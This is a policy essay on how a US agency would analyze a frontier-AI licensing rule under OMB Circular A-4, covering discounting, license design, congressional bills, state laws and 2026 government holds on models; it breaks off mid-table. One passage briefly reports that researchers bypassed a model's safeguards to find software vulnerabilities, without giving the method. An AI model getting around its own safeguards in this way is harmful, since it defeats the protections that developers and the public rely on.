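# Licensing frontier AI as the most stringent option in a Circular A-4 analysis

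## Circular A-4 and the meaning of a license

A licensing rule for frontier AI would require developers to get an agency's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. It is the most stringent of the rules usually proposed for such models. A US agency that wanted to adopt one would first have to write a regulatory analysis that explains why the government should act, compares the ways it could act, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. The instructions are in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the President's budget and oversees the agencies. According to the White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on the Circular, the analysis is meant to establish whether a federal rule is necessary at all and to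 find the least burdensome and most cost-effective design for it.

### Which rules need an analysis, and who reads it

The duty to weigh costs and benefits is older than the Circular. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 directed agencies to regulate only where economic benefits outweighed costs. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which replaced it in 1993 and remains in force, requires instead that benefits "justify" costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* treats the two orders as essentially the same, but the later wording leaves more room for benefits that nobody can put in dollars, which is important for a rule aimed at rare disasters.

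Under that order, an agency must do a full analysis of any "economically significant" rule. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an official question-and-answer document with the same title as the primer, explains that a rule qualifies if it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more in benefits, costs or transfers, or a material adverse effect on, among other things, a sector of the economy, competition, jobs or public safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023), but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. A license that kept a leading company's newest model off the market for a few months would probably meet either threshold. Separately, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires an agency to write a cost statement for a rule that may make private firms, or state,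 local and tribal governments together, spend $100 million in a year. The Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* notes that this amount rises with inflation.

Until 2025, independent commissions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were not subject to White House review of their rules. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) widened the definition of "agency" to include them. If Congress created an independent commission to license AI models, it would also have to submit its major rules for review unless Congress exempted it.

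Congress does not have to write an analysis under Circular A-4. If it passed a law that required licenses, the analysis would cover the agency's rule for carrying out the law. If the law ruled out a better option, the agency would still have to identify that constraint and estimate its cost to the public. The agency would not have to write a new analysis for each licensing decision, though it would have to give reasons for turning down an application.

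The agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a branch of OMB. OIRA reviews a rule before the agency proposes it and again before the agency makes it final, and normally has 90 days for each review, as Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* explains. Its staff can question the numbers, press for changes or send the rule back. They cannot write the rule themselves, as Winslow (2026) stresses in *What OIRA Review Adds to a Rule*. On July 31, 2026, for example, OIRA cleared a proposed Food and Drug Administration rule as "Consistent with Change", which means that the agency changed the draft during the review.

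*Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) cites OMB's annual reports to Congress to show that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no figures for benefits at all. Robinson, who has written and reviewed such analyses for four decades, cannot tell whether the cause is missing data, lack of time, weak enforcement or political convenience. An analysis of AI licensing with no firm number for the harm licensing prevents would therefore not be unusual.

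### The version in force

OMB issued the original Circular on September 17, 2003. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (Graham, 2004) told agency heads that the Circular applied to major proposed rules from January 1, 2004 and to major final rules a year later. It stood unchanged until the Biden administration published a replacement on November 9, 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie) describes the new text's default discount rate of 2%, its room for agencies to give extra weight to poorer people's gains and losses, and its broader view of effects outside the United States.

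On January 31, 2025, President Trump (2025) directed the head of OMB, in *Executive Order 14192*, to revoke the 2023 text of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 one. The same order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one. OMB revoked the 2023 text and reinstated the 2003 one on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15. The 2023 text had by then governed proposed rules for less than a year and most final rules for six weeks, based on the start dates in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023).

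The 2003 text therefore applies. The White House list of OMB memoranda, with entries up to June 24, 2026, contains no later memorandum on Circular A-4, and *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) also treats the return to the 2003 version as the current position. The wider mandate also remains in place. In November 2026, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center were still arguing that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from it, in an article excerpted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026). Web searches can easily mislead readers about which version is current. PolicyRisk, on a page updated in May 2026, lists the Circular as "revised November 9, 2023". The Biden White House's archived page *Regulatory Matters* labels the 2003 text "superseded and rescinded", which was correct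 when the page was posted.

The Circular is guidance that OMB bases on Executive Order 12866 and the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, a statute on reporting the costs and benefits of rules. Agencies follow it because the President can require them to, but courts apply other law when they review a rule.

The change of version matters for an AI license. Under the 2003 text, the main analysis covers benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States, and the agency reports effects abroad separately. If a dangerous American model did half its damage overseas, the main total would exclude that half. Its higher discount rates also reduce the present value of harms far in the future.

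### Need, alternatives, benefits and costs

The first of the three elements of a regulatory analysis under the Circular is a statement of need. The agency should normally identify a market failure, meaning a reason why private decisions go wrong without the rule, and explain why a federal rule would do better than the courts, the states or the market itself. For frontier AI the obvious candidate is an externality, which here means harm that falls on outsiders. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss and the developer bears little.

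The second element is a set of alternatives. The Circular's list includes doing nothing, information requirements, fees and other market incentives, later compliance dates, lighter duties for small firms, and different levels of stringency. OMB also said it preferred performance standards to design standards, because they let firms look for the cheapest way to reach a required result.

The third element is an evaluation of the benefits and costs of the main alternatives. Analysts measure each alternative against a baseline, the best forecast of the world without the rule. They express effects in dollars where they can, quantify others in different units, and describe the rest. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, they add a formal analysis of uncertainty. Robinson highlights a sentence in both versions of the Circular to the effect that nobody can do this well "according to a formula".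 The work does rest on a few concepts, however, all of which apply to licensing.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that people give up. If an engineer spends a week on a license application, the cost is the value of what she would otherwise have built. A fee that the developer pays to the government is a transfer, since the money only changes hands, and analysts report it separately from costs. The value that users lose while a finished model waits for approval could count as either a cost or a negative benefit. Robinson observes that, in general, such choices don't change the net result as long as the sign is right.

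The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If each of a million people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $142 million to avoid ten expected deaths, or $14.2 million for each. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Circular leaves the choice of figure to each agency.

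Discounting converts a future sum to its present value, so an amount *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the yearly discount rate after inflation. Under the 2003 text, agencies report results at 3%, which approximates how people trade spending now against spending later, and at 7%, which approximates the average pre-tax return on private investment. A benefit of $100 million ten years away counts as about $74 million at 3% and $51 million at 7%. At thirty years, the figures fall to $41 million and $13 million. The 7% rate tends to weigh against a license because its costs begin when the first model waits for approval, while the disaster it might prevent could be many years off. The 7% figure comes from Circular A-94, OMB's guidance on federal spending programs. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 text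 of that document as well. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thought its proposed rate of 1.7% was too low and falsely precise, but he did not defend 7% either. He suggested a default of 3%, with 2% as the low case and 4% or 5% as the high one.

Analysts use break-even analysis, which the Circular also calls threshold analysis, when they cannot measure a benefit. They calculate how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to cover its costs. A rule that costs $142 million a year and whose only benefit is fewer deaths breaks even at ten deaths avoided a year. For a rare disaster, they can calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the probability of the disaster. For example, a hypothetical rule that costs $1 billion a year and guards against a $200 billion loss breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by half a percentage point. The calculation does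 not show whether the rule would lower the chance by that much.

### Total effects, incremental effects and the three-option rule

Under the Circular, an agency reports each option's total effects, measured against the baseline, and its incremental effects, measured against the next less stringent option.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that a mild rule costs $100 million a year and brings benefits of $300 million, while a strict rule costs $250 million and brings $400 million. Both beat the baseline, the mild rule by $200 million and the strict one by $150 million. But moving from the mild rule to the strict one adds $150 million in costs and only $100 million in benefits, so the incremental net benefit is minus $50 million. A defender of AI licensing therefore has to show that a license beats the best milder rule, not only that its benefits exceed its costs. Much of the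 good that people expect from a license might come from the milder rule anyway.

To make such comparisons, an agency should generally analyze at least three options: the one it prefers, a more stringent one with larger benefits and presumably larger costs, and a less stringent one with lower costs and presumably smaller benefits. If an agency preferred mandatory tests for frontier models, the stricter option could be a license and the milder one a duty to publish safety plans. An analysis can therefore include a license even if no one at the agency expects to require one.

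As an exception, the agency need not examine anything stricter than its preferred option when that option is already at or near the limit of technical feasibility. This exception suits a limit on smokestack emissions that the best available filter can barely meet. It suits a license less well, because a ban on training models above a certain size would be stricter and is technically feasible. An agency that preferred a license and wanted to leave out a ban would do better to rely on another part of the Circular, which makes the number of alternatives to study in detail a matter of judgment.

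### What makes a rule a license

Licensing, or prior approval, is a legal requirement that an agency approve an activity before it begins. Public debate often confuses licensing with several other instruments that also impose duties on firms.

| Instrument | What the firm must do | When it may begin | Example in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the agency its name and details | As soon as it has filed | Food plants register with the Food and Drug Administration |
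| Disclosure | Publish or report certain facts | At once, provided it makes the facts known | Nutrition labels |
| Performance standard | Achieve a measurable result by any method | When the firm itself is satisfied that it complies | Car makers certify their own brakes |
| Recall power | Repair or withdraw a product if the agency orders it | At once | The car-safety regulator can order a recall |
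| License | Apply, supply evidence and wait | Only after the agency approves | New drugs |

The simplest difference between a license and the first four instruments is that a firm that needs a license cannot operate until the agency acts. An understaffed licensing office therefore holds up safe products along with dangerous ones, while an understaffed registry only inconveniences the people who want to use its data. Delay and staffing are side issues for most rules, but they are central costs of licensing. A license also determines who may enter a market, and the Circular contains a presumption against controls of that kind.

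A rule's name is a poor guide to whether it is a license. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly enough to include a registration, a charter or any "other form of permission". The distinction depends on whether a company may proceed when the agency does not act. US law on new industrial chemicals shows how a small change in wording can turn a notice requirement into something close to a license. Before 2016, a manufacturer notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could start production after 90 days if the agency had not acted. Congress then amended the law to require the agency to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. The form and the review period stayed much the same, but a manufacturer could no longer start production just because the agency had not acted.

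The instruments can also overlap. A licensing agency needs some test for approval, and that test may be a performance standard. Most licenses also come with conditions, and the agency's ability to suspend or revoke these licenses gives it much of what a recall power would. If the next milder option already includes mandatory tests and a power to order a model withdrawn, a license adds only the ban on starting before the agency approves. The incremental analysis then has to value that ban alone.

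## Defining the licensing option and the options it is compared with

The phrase "licensing frontier AI" is too vague to support a cost estimate, because it could mean a two-week check on three models a year or a year-long inquiry before every update. Six choices explain most of the difference: which models need a license, what event triggers the need for one, what test the developer must meet, who has the burden of proof, what happens if the agency misses its deadline, and how updates, renewals and revocations work.

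### Two blueprints

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) distinguish a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop it. To get a deployment license, a developer would show that its model meets safety standards, much as a drug company does before it sells a drug. To get a development license, it might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses risks before each training run. They did not recommend licenses for the models of 2023. They think a license makes sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. The condition that other approaches look inadequate is close to the incremental test in Circular A-4, since both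 depend on what a license adds to a milder rule.

*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further into procedure. It borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft, and has four main steps:

1. Before training, a developer that plans to use more computing power than a set threshold applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, gives a timeline and forecasts how the model's capabilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
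2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis", a line-by-line list of what the model must satisfy before release. The developer plans experiments for each line.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and compares them with the list.
4. If the model satisfies the list, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of legal release, and instructions for safety measures afterwards.

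The second step is the hardest. An aircraft regulator can draw on decades of crashes and engineering data when it writes its list of requirements, but no one has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* names five main challenges, including choosing the requirements and designing reliable experiments. The other three are developers that use models without permission, a computing threshold that may cover safe models, and the burden on American innovation.

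### Which models, and at what point

The simplest way to define the covered models is by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes a June 2026 House draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold for their developers. Both numbers are easy to check, and a developer knows in advance whether it will exceed them. But as Anderljung and colleagues point out, better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model, so they treat computing power as only a first filter. A fixed computing threshold will tend to miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve. A revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a small firm that builds something dangerous.

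The alternative is to define models by what they can do. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* dates the bill's introduction to July 21. This definition is tied more directly to the danger, but it leaves developers less certain whether the law applies to them. The bill provides for a board to work out which capabilities count and a procedure for contesting registration.

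Coverage affects costs more predictably than it affects benefits. If an agency extends a licensing requirement from ten models a year to forty, it pays for roughly four times as many reviews and delays four times as many launches. The benefit grows much less if most of the danger lies in the ten most capable models.

The definition also limits the choice of trigger. An agency that licenses training cannot measure the model's capabilities beforehand, so it has to rely on planned computing power or on forecasts. An agency that licenses release has better evidence because it can test the finished model, but a license at that stage comes too late for some risks. Anderljung and colleagues note that thieves can steal a model before release, that developers often use models internally first, and that some models may never go on general sale because their developers use them to produce other things.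 They cite two precedents for earlier control: US rules on test flights of experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins.

A license for internal use would fall between the other two. In September 2026, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asked the Senate for mandatory independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment. The coalition did not ask for a license, but requiring one before internal deployment could be expensive because AI companies use their newest models in their own research before they sell them. Under a training license, a developer waiting for permission may have to leave chips idle or use them for less valuable work, but an early refusal saves it the cost of training a model that it could never have released.

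### The test and the burden of proof

A licensing test can depend on whether the developer followed a procedure, whether the risk is below a ceiling, or whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks. A procedural test is the cheapest to apply, but a dangerous model can pass it if the developer followed the procedure. A risk ceiling protects people better if the risk can be measured. The House draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk by reference to a model's anticipated benefits. This is the closest to Circular A-4's approach, but it would require an agency to forecast each model's economic value as well as its dangers.

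The test also needs a definition of the harm it is meant to prevent. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic proposed a bill with a numerical definition. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026), the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are valued at $710 million, which is the same order of magnitude as the $1 billion limit. A license based on this threshold would leave smaller harms to other laws, so an analyst could not count preventing them among its intended benefits.

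A license with unclear criteria can be costly even when the agency approves every application. In an August letter about federal restrictions on access to AI models, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) warned that developers who cannot predict such restrictions may delay deployment or move resources away from frontier work. A license with unpublished criteria would have the same effect. An agency can reduce this cost by publishing the criteria early, but developers may then train their models to do well on the published tests.

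The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that after every available test, experts still see a 5% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe. A rule requiring the developer to show that the chance is below 1% would keep the model off the market, while a rule requiring the agency to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not would allow the model to be sold.

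The agency will make mistakes whether the burden of proof is on the developer or on the agency itself. A false stop occurs when the agency refuses or holds back a model that would have been safe, and a missed danger occurs when it approves a model that then causes serious harm. Putting the burden on the developer leads to more false stops and fewer missed dangers than putting it on the agency. Better tests can reduce both. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that the world lacked a robust, comprehensive set of evaluations, and as long as that is so, many cases will be decided by who has the burden of proof.

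Senate negotiators have considered a compromise. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that companies might have to demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could then request proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer would have to produce evidence only when the secretary asked for it, whereas a license would require evidence every time.

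### Silence, updates and revocation

If a license requires the agency's explicit approval, a backlog turns into a temporary ban. Automatic approval at the end of the review period limits the delay to that period, but an overworked agency will approve models that nobody has examined.

US drug law has used both rules. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Congress responded the next year with a law that, as *Certified Safe* recounts, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to deny a new drug. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. Amendments in 1962 required the agency's explicit approval before a drug could be sold and extended the review period to 180 days. The FDA still applies the older rule to human trials of new drugs, which a company may begin 30 days after it files its plans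 unless the agency objects. An AI law could likewise treat the regulator's silence as consent for training but require explicit approval for release.

Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act imposes a waiting period but doesn't require approval. A provider must give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), at least 21 days before release. The NSA can offer security guidance, which the bill describes as voluntary, and the provider may release the model after 21 days even if the NSA objects. The penalty clause is badly drafted, because the offense is failing to give access, but the fine of at least $100,000 a day runs for as long as the model is available without the voluntary guidance. A provider can avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and granting access within seven days of a notice.

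A three-week wait may cost a developer little, because it can often use the time to prepare its launch and knows when the wait will end. A developer cannot plan this way during an open-ended review.

Developers often retrain their models on new data, connect them to new tools, and add or remove safeguards, so a licensing regulator must decide when an updated model counts as a new product. Drug and aircraft regulators face this problem less often. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval may fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. If a company releases one new model and ten updates a year, treating every update as a new product would require eleven reviews instead of one. Exempting all updates would let a developer win approval for a weak model and then make it more capable without further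 review.

An agency could require a new review only when tests show a substantial gain in dangerous capabilities. It could also approve a plan for future changes along with the model, as Congress has allowed the FDA to do for medical devices since 2022. More radically, it could license the company instead of each model, an option Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote. That would sharply reduce the number of reviews, but the agency would know less about any particular model.

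A model's risks can change after release, for example when users find ways around its safeguards. Annual renewal requires the agency to review the model again, but it also leaves the developer's customers unsure whether the product will still be available next year. The Administrative Procedure Act reduces that uncertainty by keeping the old license valid until the agency decides, provided that the license covers a continuing activity and its holder applies for renewal on time. If the agency doesn't act, the developer therefore keeps its license, even if inaction would have blocked its first application. Before an agency revokes a license, the same statute generally requires it to give the holder notice and a chance to comply, with exceptions for willful violations and urgent threats to public health or safety. An AI licensing law would have to rely on those exceptions, or create its own,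 to allow revocation within hours.

### The proposals in Congress

Few federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 amount to licensing. The shift away from licensing is clearest in two proposals from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their 2023 framework called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their later bill, S. 2938, would instead create a testing program in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The U.S. Senate text of a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn contains a program with the same name.

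In September 2026 Warner proposed a second, unnumbered bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Roll Call mentions no requirement that developers wait for approval before releasing a model. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges".

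The draft that Cruz has been negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar comes closest to a license. According to Reuters' account, relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

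A government's power to block is effectively a licensing requirement if the developer must wait for the government to decide not to use it. If the developer may proceed in the meantime, the power is a veto, and the company bears no cost in the many cases where the government does not object.

Several other bills rely on information or on action after release. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a public registry of large frontier developers and require incident reports within 72 hours (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Another House bill would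 let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation and that Senate talks had stalled. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that sponsors of several older bills were trying to revive them after AI researchers issued public warnings.

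| Proposal | Before release | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department tests the model | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | NSA has access for at least 21 days | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026 |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Board has access for at least 45 days | Cruz blocked passage by unanimous consent on September 29, 2026 |
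| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government may block the release | No published text by September 14, 2026; on September 29 Cruz said that any committee vote would have to follow the election |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers join a public registry | Text dated July 22, 2026; sponsors were promoting it in September |
| Kill-switch bill | Developer builds in a way to shut the model down | Public since July 2026; a sponsor was promoting it in September |

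Politicians' comparisons with other industries do not show which design they want. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) reported in July that he likened mandatory AI testing to safety standards for drugs and cars, but only drugs need approval before sale.

### The four options

The proposals fall into four broad options, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Option | Before training | Before release | After release | Closest proposal |
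|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing | Developer publishes a safety framework | Developer reports incidents | FRONTIER Act |
| Testing and recall | Nothing | Independent testers and auditors examine the model; developer decides whether to release it | Agency can order the model withdrawn | Warner's AI Safety Board bill, plus a recall power |
| Release license | Nothing | Agency must approve the model | Agency can suspend or revoke the license | Deployment license in Anderljung and colleagues |
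| Training-and-release license | Agency must approve a large training run | Agency must approve the model | Agency can suspend or revoke the license | *Certified Safe* |

State laws already require some disclosure, so an analyst can credit a federal disclosure option only with what it adds to them. The FRONTIER Act only approximately matches this option, because it also deals with auditors.

For a fair comparison, all four options should cover the same models. The last three should also use the same safety standard, so that a release license differs from testing and recall only in who decides on the release. Under testing and recall, the developer may release a model once the tests are complete, and the agency can order a withdrawal only if it shows that the model fails the standard. Under either license, the developer has the burden of proof and may not proceed unless the agency approves.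 An update needs a new approval only if it substantially increases dangerous capabilities.

These settings make the licenses strict but not extreme. Internal use doesn't need a separate license, though the agency could set conditions on it when approving training. The agency could also grant automatic approval after a deadline, which would make a release license close to the Senate draft's power to block. An analyst can test these variants separately.

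### Whether a license is the most stringent option

A rule's stringency depends on when the government steps in, how demanding the standard is and how reliably the agency enforces it. Requiring prior approval therefore doesn't by itself make a rule the most stringent. In 1937 the manufacturer's own laboratory checked the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide for flavor, appearance and fragrance before the drug was shipped, and an agency that based its licenses on those three tests would have approved it.

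An example with invented figures shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year. A lenient license has an easy test that every model passes, and approval is automatic after 30 days. It causes 600 model-days of delay and stops no models. A recall rule sets a demanding standard and lets the agency withdraw models after release. Under this rule, developers hold back four models for 180 days each to fix faults, which causes 720 model-days of delay, and the agency withdraws one other model. The rule prevents some harm. The recall rule is the more stringent of the two in the Circular's sense because it has larger benefits and larger costs.

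The comparison assumes that developers take the recall rule seriously. A company that cares only about profit will comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it gains by ignoring the rule. If a new model earned $50 million a day, the minimum fine in S. 5061 would take 0.2% of that income and the minimum in S. 2938 would take 2%. Those fines alone might not deter such a company, although courts could impose more. An order to withdraw the model would cost it $50 million a day. But a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because users can keep their copies. In that case, a demanding standard with a recall power works mainly through fear of the penalty.

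An agency can also make a license look better than it is by tightening the standard at the same time. Suppose that a lax standard with recall prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, a strict standard with recall prevents $300 million, and the same strict standard with a license prevents $350 million. Compared with the lax standard, the license seems to add $250 million. Prior approval adds only $50 million of that, and the rest comes from the stricter standard, which the agency could have enforced by recall. An opponent could instead compare a license under a lax standard with recall under a strict one, and conclude that prior approval increases expected harm.

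A license is more stringent for a developer than testing and recall if both options have the same coverage and standard, and if a regulator's failure to respond counts as a refusal. The developer must do everything that testing and recall would require, and then wait for a decision. A license that covers both training and release adds a second wait. Costs therefore rise from each option to the next, unless a clear early approval saves the developer from expensive mistakes.

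The benefits will usually rise as well, but they may not. Reviewers who are busy with applications have less time to watch models already in use. Approval can also protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that makers of medical devices with full FDA approval are largely immune from state lawsuits over the safety of the approved design. In an earlier case, it had allowed such suits over devices that reached the market through a lighter FDA review. If Congress or the courts treated an AI license like full FDA approval, people harmed by an approved model could lose a claim they would have kept under testing and recall, and the developer would have less reason to be careful after approval. An analyst would have to subtract that loss from the benefit of the license.

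## The baseline: state laws and informal federal approval of AI models

An agency measures every option against the baseline, so an error in the baseline affects every estimate of costs and benefits. The agency does not count the costs and benefits of what developers would do without the rule. If a company already spends $20 million a year on safety tests and a new rule requires exactly those tests, the rule adds little cost beyond paperwork and does not make the company's models safer.

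Because the baseline is a forecast, it may differ from the world today. Under the 2003 Circular, the agency should account for changes in the market, other governments' rules and how well firms comply with them. If more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the results, the agency should consider using each. Frontier AI is such a case because federal officials influenced when two leading companies could offer their newest models in the summer of 2026, and it is hard to predict whether that practice will last.

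### What developers already do

Three states have laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and endorses mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

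| State law | In force from | Notable duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

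None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval, so they don't directly change the main cost or the main benefit of a license. But they reduce how much the milder federal options can add. From 2028, for example, the Illinois audits will overlap with part of the testing-and-recall option. If a federal licensing act overrode the state laws, the analyst would have to subtract from its benefits the protection those laws would have given.

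Developers also take precautions that no law requires. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5. It offered the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes several weeks of attempts to find weaknesses in that model's protections. If a license required the same work, the analyst would not count that work as a benefit of licensing. But companies can revise their policies, so the analyst has to judge whether these precautions would last through a few more years of competition.

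The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, also had voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed.

### The executive order and the two holds

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is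 covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because agencies keep any power they have under other laws, as section 5 confirms.

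The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

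The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that it rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export license. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to search its models for security weaknesses and fix them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use.

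Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first request to an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which a source had confirmed the day before. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

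| Model | Hold began | Government decision | Access | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12 | June 30 | July 1 | 19 |
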